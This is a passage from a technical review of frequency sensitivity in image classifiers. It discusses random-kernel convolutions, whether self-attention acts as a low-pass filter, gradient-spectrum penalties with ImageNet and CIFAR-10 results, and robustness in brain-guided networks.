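The number of weights in each kernel explains where the gap closes. In a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels, each output has nine kernel weights per input channel. A learned mixture of nine or more random units per output can match any such set of weights, so the frozen layer can represent everything an ordinary layer can. With eight units, it almost can. A 9×9 kernel would need 81 units, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that larger kernels do need more mixing. They also found that large learned kernels vary mostly near their centre, a pattern that evenly spread random weights reproduce poorly.

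Individual kernels therefore do not need to be frequency-selective, because the mixing weights can make their combinations selective. These combined kernels may be as selective as learned ones, so the experiment does not show that the network can do without selective filters. Examining each stored kernel separately would miss any such selectivity.

Guth and Ménard ran a stricter test by restricting the available patterns. They built a network from five frozen patterns and their negatives. Its mixing step cannot reproduce every possible kernel, yet the network kept most of its accuracy. The network applies ReLU before mixing, but this loses no information about the filtered image, because subtracting the rectified output of a pattern's negative from the rectified output of the pattern restores the original output.

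Lindeberg and colleagues also replaced every depthwise kernel in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest of their eight idealised filters, adjusting only the filter's scale and adding a constant. Without further training, the best set of filters gave 65.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet. When the other weights were trained alongside such filters, accuracy nearly matched that of a network with learned kernels. The exact shape of a kernel therefore matters much more when the other weights have already adapted to it.

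### Attention in place of convolution

Vision transformers replace most convolutions with self-attention, in which each position takes an average of values from all positions, with weights that depend on the image content. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) argued that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass one. They took the Fourier transform of the channels at successive depths and subtracted the log amplitude at zero frequency from that at the highest frequency. This difference generally fell across attention blocks, and it rose across convolutions and the transformer's position-by-position layers. They also added noise at different frequencies to the input and found that the transformer was more resistant than a ResNet to high-frequency noise.

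The arithmetic of averaging supports half of the claim. Attention weights $a_d$ are never negative and sum to 1. If they depended only on the offset $d$ between positions, the frequency response along a row would satisfy

$$\Bigl|\sum_d a_d\,e^{-iud}\Bigr|\le\sum_d a_d=1,$$

with equality at zero frequency. Such an average can weaken a grating but never amplify it. If a position attends only to itself, however, all frequencies pass equally. A layer also has several attention heads, and by subtracting a local average in one head from the unchanged signal in another, it can form a high-pass filter. In practice the weights vary with the content, so attention has no fixed frequency response.

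Convolution does not inherently favor low or high frequencies, since a kernel can be a blur or a Laplacian, and the surveys of trained kernels found more blurring in deeper layers. The rise in high-frequency amplitude that Park and Kim measured need not come from the kernels. It also occurred in a layer that processes each position separately and so has no spatial kernel. That layer's nonlinear step can create harmonics, and its mixing of channels can give more weight to those with fine detail.

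Their measure also concerns frequencies on the grid of a hidden layer, while tests of whole classifiers vary frequencies in the photograph. Those tests show no consistent difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to higher frequencies than the convolutional InceptionV3, but Caro and colleagues' attacks on transformers used lower frequencies than their attacks on convolutional networks did. The two CLIP ResNets that Chang and colleagues tested in 2025 also differed from each other. Transformers and convolutional networks also differ in how they divide up the image, in normalisation and often in training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of attention.

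### Penalties on frequency sensitivity

Instead of changing the architecture, Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. It uses the share $P_k$ of the gradient's power that falls in the ring at distance $k$ from zero frequency. To make a network rely on low frequencies in images $N$ pixels wide, they minimised

$$\ell+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Similar penalties favoured middle or high frequencies, and a fourth spread the sensitivity evenly over the rings. In each case, the measured sensitivity moved as intended. The table gives ResNet50 accuracy in percent with $\lambda=0.5$. The first four columns of results use 25 ImageNet classes.

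| Sensitivity favoured | Ordinary images | Up to 20 cycles per image | Defocus blur | Fog | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, up to 7 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 94.9 | 24.9 |
| Low | 84.4 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 43.5 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Middle | 86.2 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 90.6 | 71.5 |
| High | 87.3 | 52.2 | 60.4 | 51.1 | 93.5 | 34.5 |
| All rings equally | 88.5 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 69.3 |

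The low-pass results on CIFAR-10 are strong evidence that a network's frequency bias is adjustable, because accuracy on heavily filtered images more than tripled with the same architecture and training images. The network favouring low frequencies also lost much more accuracy when the researchers cut images into four squares and shuffled them, falling to 43.2 percent compared with 66.5 percent for the network trained without a penalty. The researchers take this as a sign that it relied on global structure.

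On the larger images, the penalties may have reduced overfitting in general as well as shifting the frequencies. Three of the four penalties raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and even the one favouring high frequencies helped slightly with blur.

The penalty for equal rings also favours low frequencies. Outer rings contain more frequencies, so equal power in every ring means that each high frequency receives less power than each low one. This may help explain why, on the ImageNet classes, the network trained with this penalty did almost as well on low-pass images as the one trained to favour low frequencies. On low-pass CIFAR-10 images, however, it scored 15 points lower.

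Training on filtered images works much less well than using these penalties. A network trained only on the middle frequencies of CIFAR-10 reached about 33 percent accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 90.6 percent for a network trained with the middle-frequency penalty. Filtering removes information from the training images, while the penalty leaves them intact and limits only how steeply the output may respond to changes in the image.

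### Chosen bands and brain-guided networks

In 2026, Shao and colleagues studied networks whose second-to-last layer had also been trained to match brain-scanner recordings of people looking at photographs. The networks were more robust when the recordings came from regions further along the visual pathway, from V1 up to an area at the border of the temporal and occipital lobes. Random signals, or recordings paired with the wrong images, did not give the same benefit, so the extra training objective alone cannot explain it.

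The more robust networks were more sensitive below 3.5 cycles per image and from 28 to 56 cycles, the band people rely on, and less sensitive between 7 and 14 cycles and above 56. These correlations are not independent, because Shao and colleagues measured each band's share of the total, so a larger share for one band leaves less for the rest.

To steer new networks towards a band by scrambling the phases outside it, they drew a random phase $\phi_r$ for each frequency with phase $\phi$ and computed

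$$\phi'=\arg\bigl(Me^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\bigr),$$

where the mask $M$ is close to 1 inside the band and falls towards 0 outside it. The amplitudes stayed the same. Scrambling destroys edges in the affected frequencies but preserves the power spectrum, so a network could still use the average strength of those bands, much as it uses texture. The spectra of adversarial perturbations nevertheless confirmed that sensitivity had moved towards the intended band.

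Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and attacked them at seven strengths. Steering the networks towards 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust than ordinary training did, and the loss grew when they scrambled 50 percent of the training images instead of 30 percent. Combining that band with the lowest frequencies came closest to the brain-guided networks' sensitivity, but still left the networks less robust than ordinary training did.

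The paper is inconsistent about whether steering towards low frequencies alone has a small benefit. Its results section reports slight gains, but its methods section describes all the steered networks as "comparable to or lower than" the baseline.

To test the role of low frequencies more fairly, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks with a recipe matched as closely as possible to that of the brain-guided ones. For one network, the altered images kept only the lowest frequencies. Its sensitivity shifted about twice as far as in the brain-guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The other used a mixture of wider low-pass masks, and its sensitivity shifted up to four times as far. It was only as robust as a network guided by one intermediate region, whose sensitivity to low frequencies had barely changed. Reliance on low frequencies therefore accounts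 for at most a small part of the benefit of brain guidance.

The researchers also tried the reverse, scrambling one band and leaving the others intact. Disrupting the band from 28 to 56 cycles reduced robustness, but disrupting the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. A network may need low frequencies to be robust, even if relying on them more does not make it robust.

The brain-guided networks also arranged images differently in their internal representations. Shao and colleagues measured the distances between the representations of 1,000 photographs and compared them with the corresponding distances in brain activity. Most of the steered networks resembled the brain about as much as ordinary networks did, and far less than the brain-guided networks did. The researchers caution that changing the training images may not reproduce the effect of frequency tuning built into individual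 neurons.
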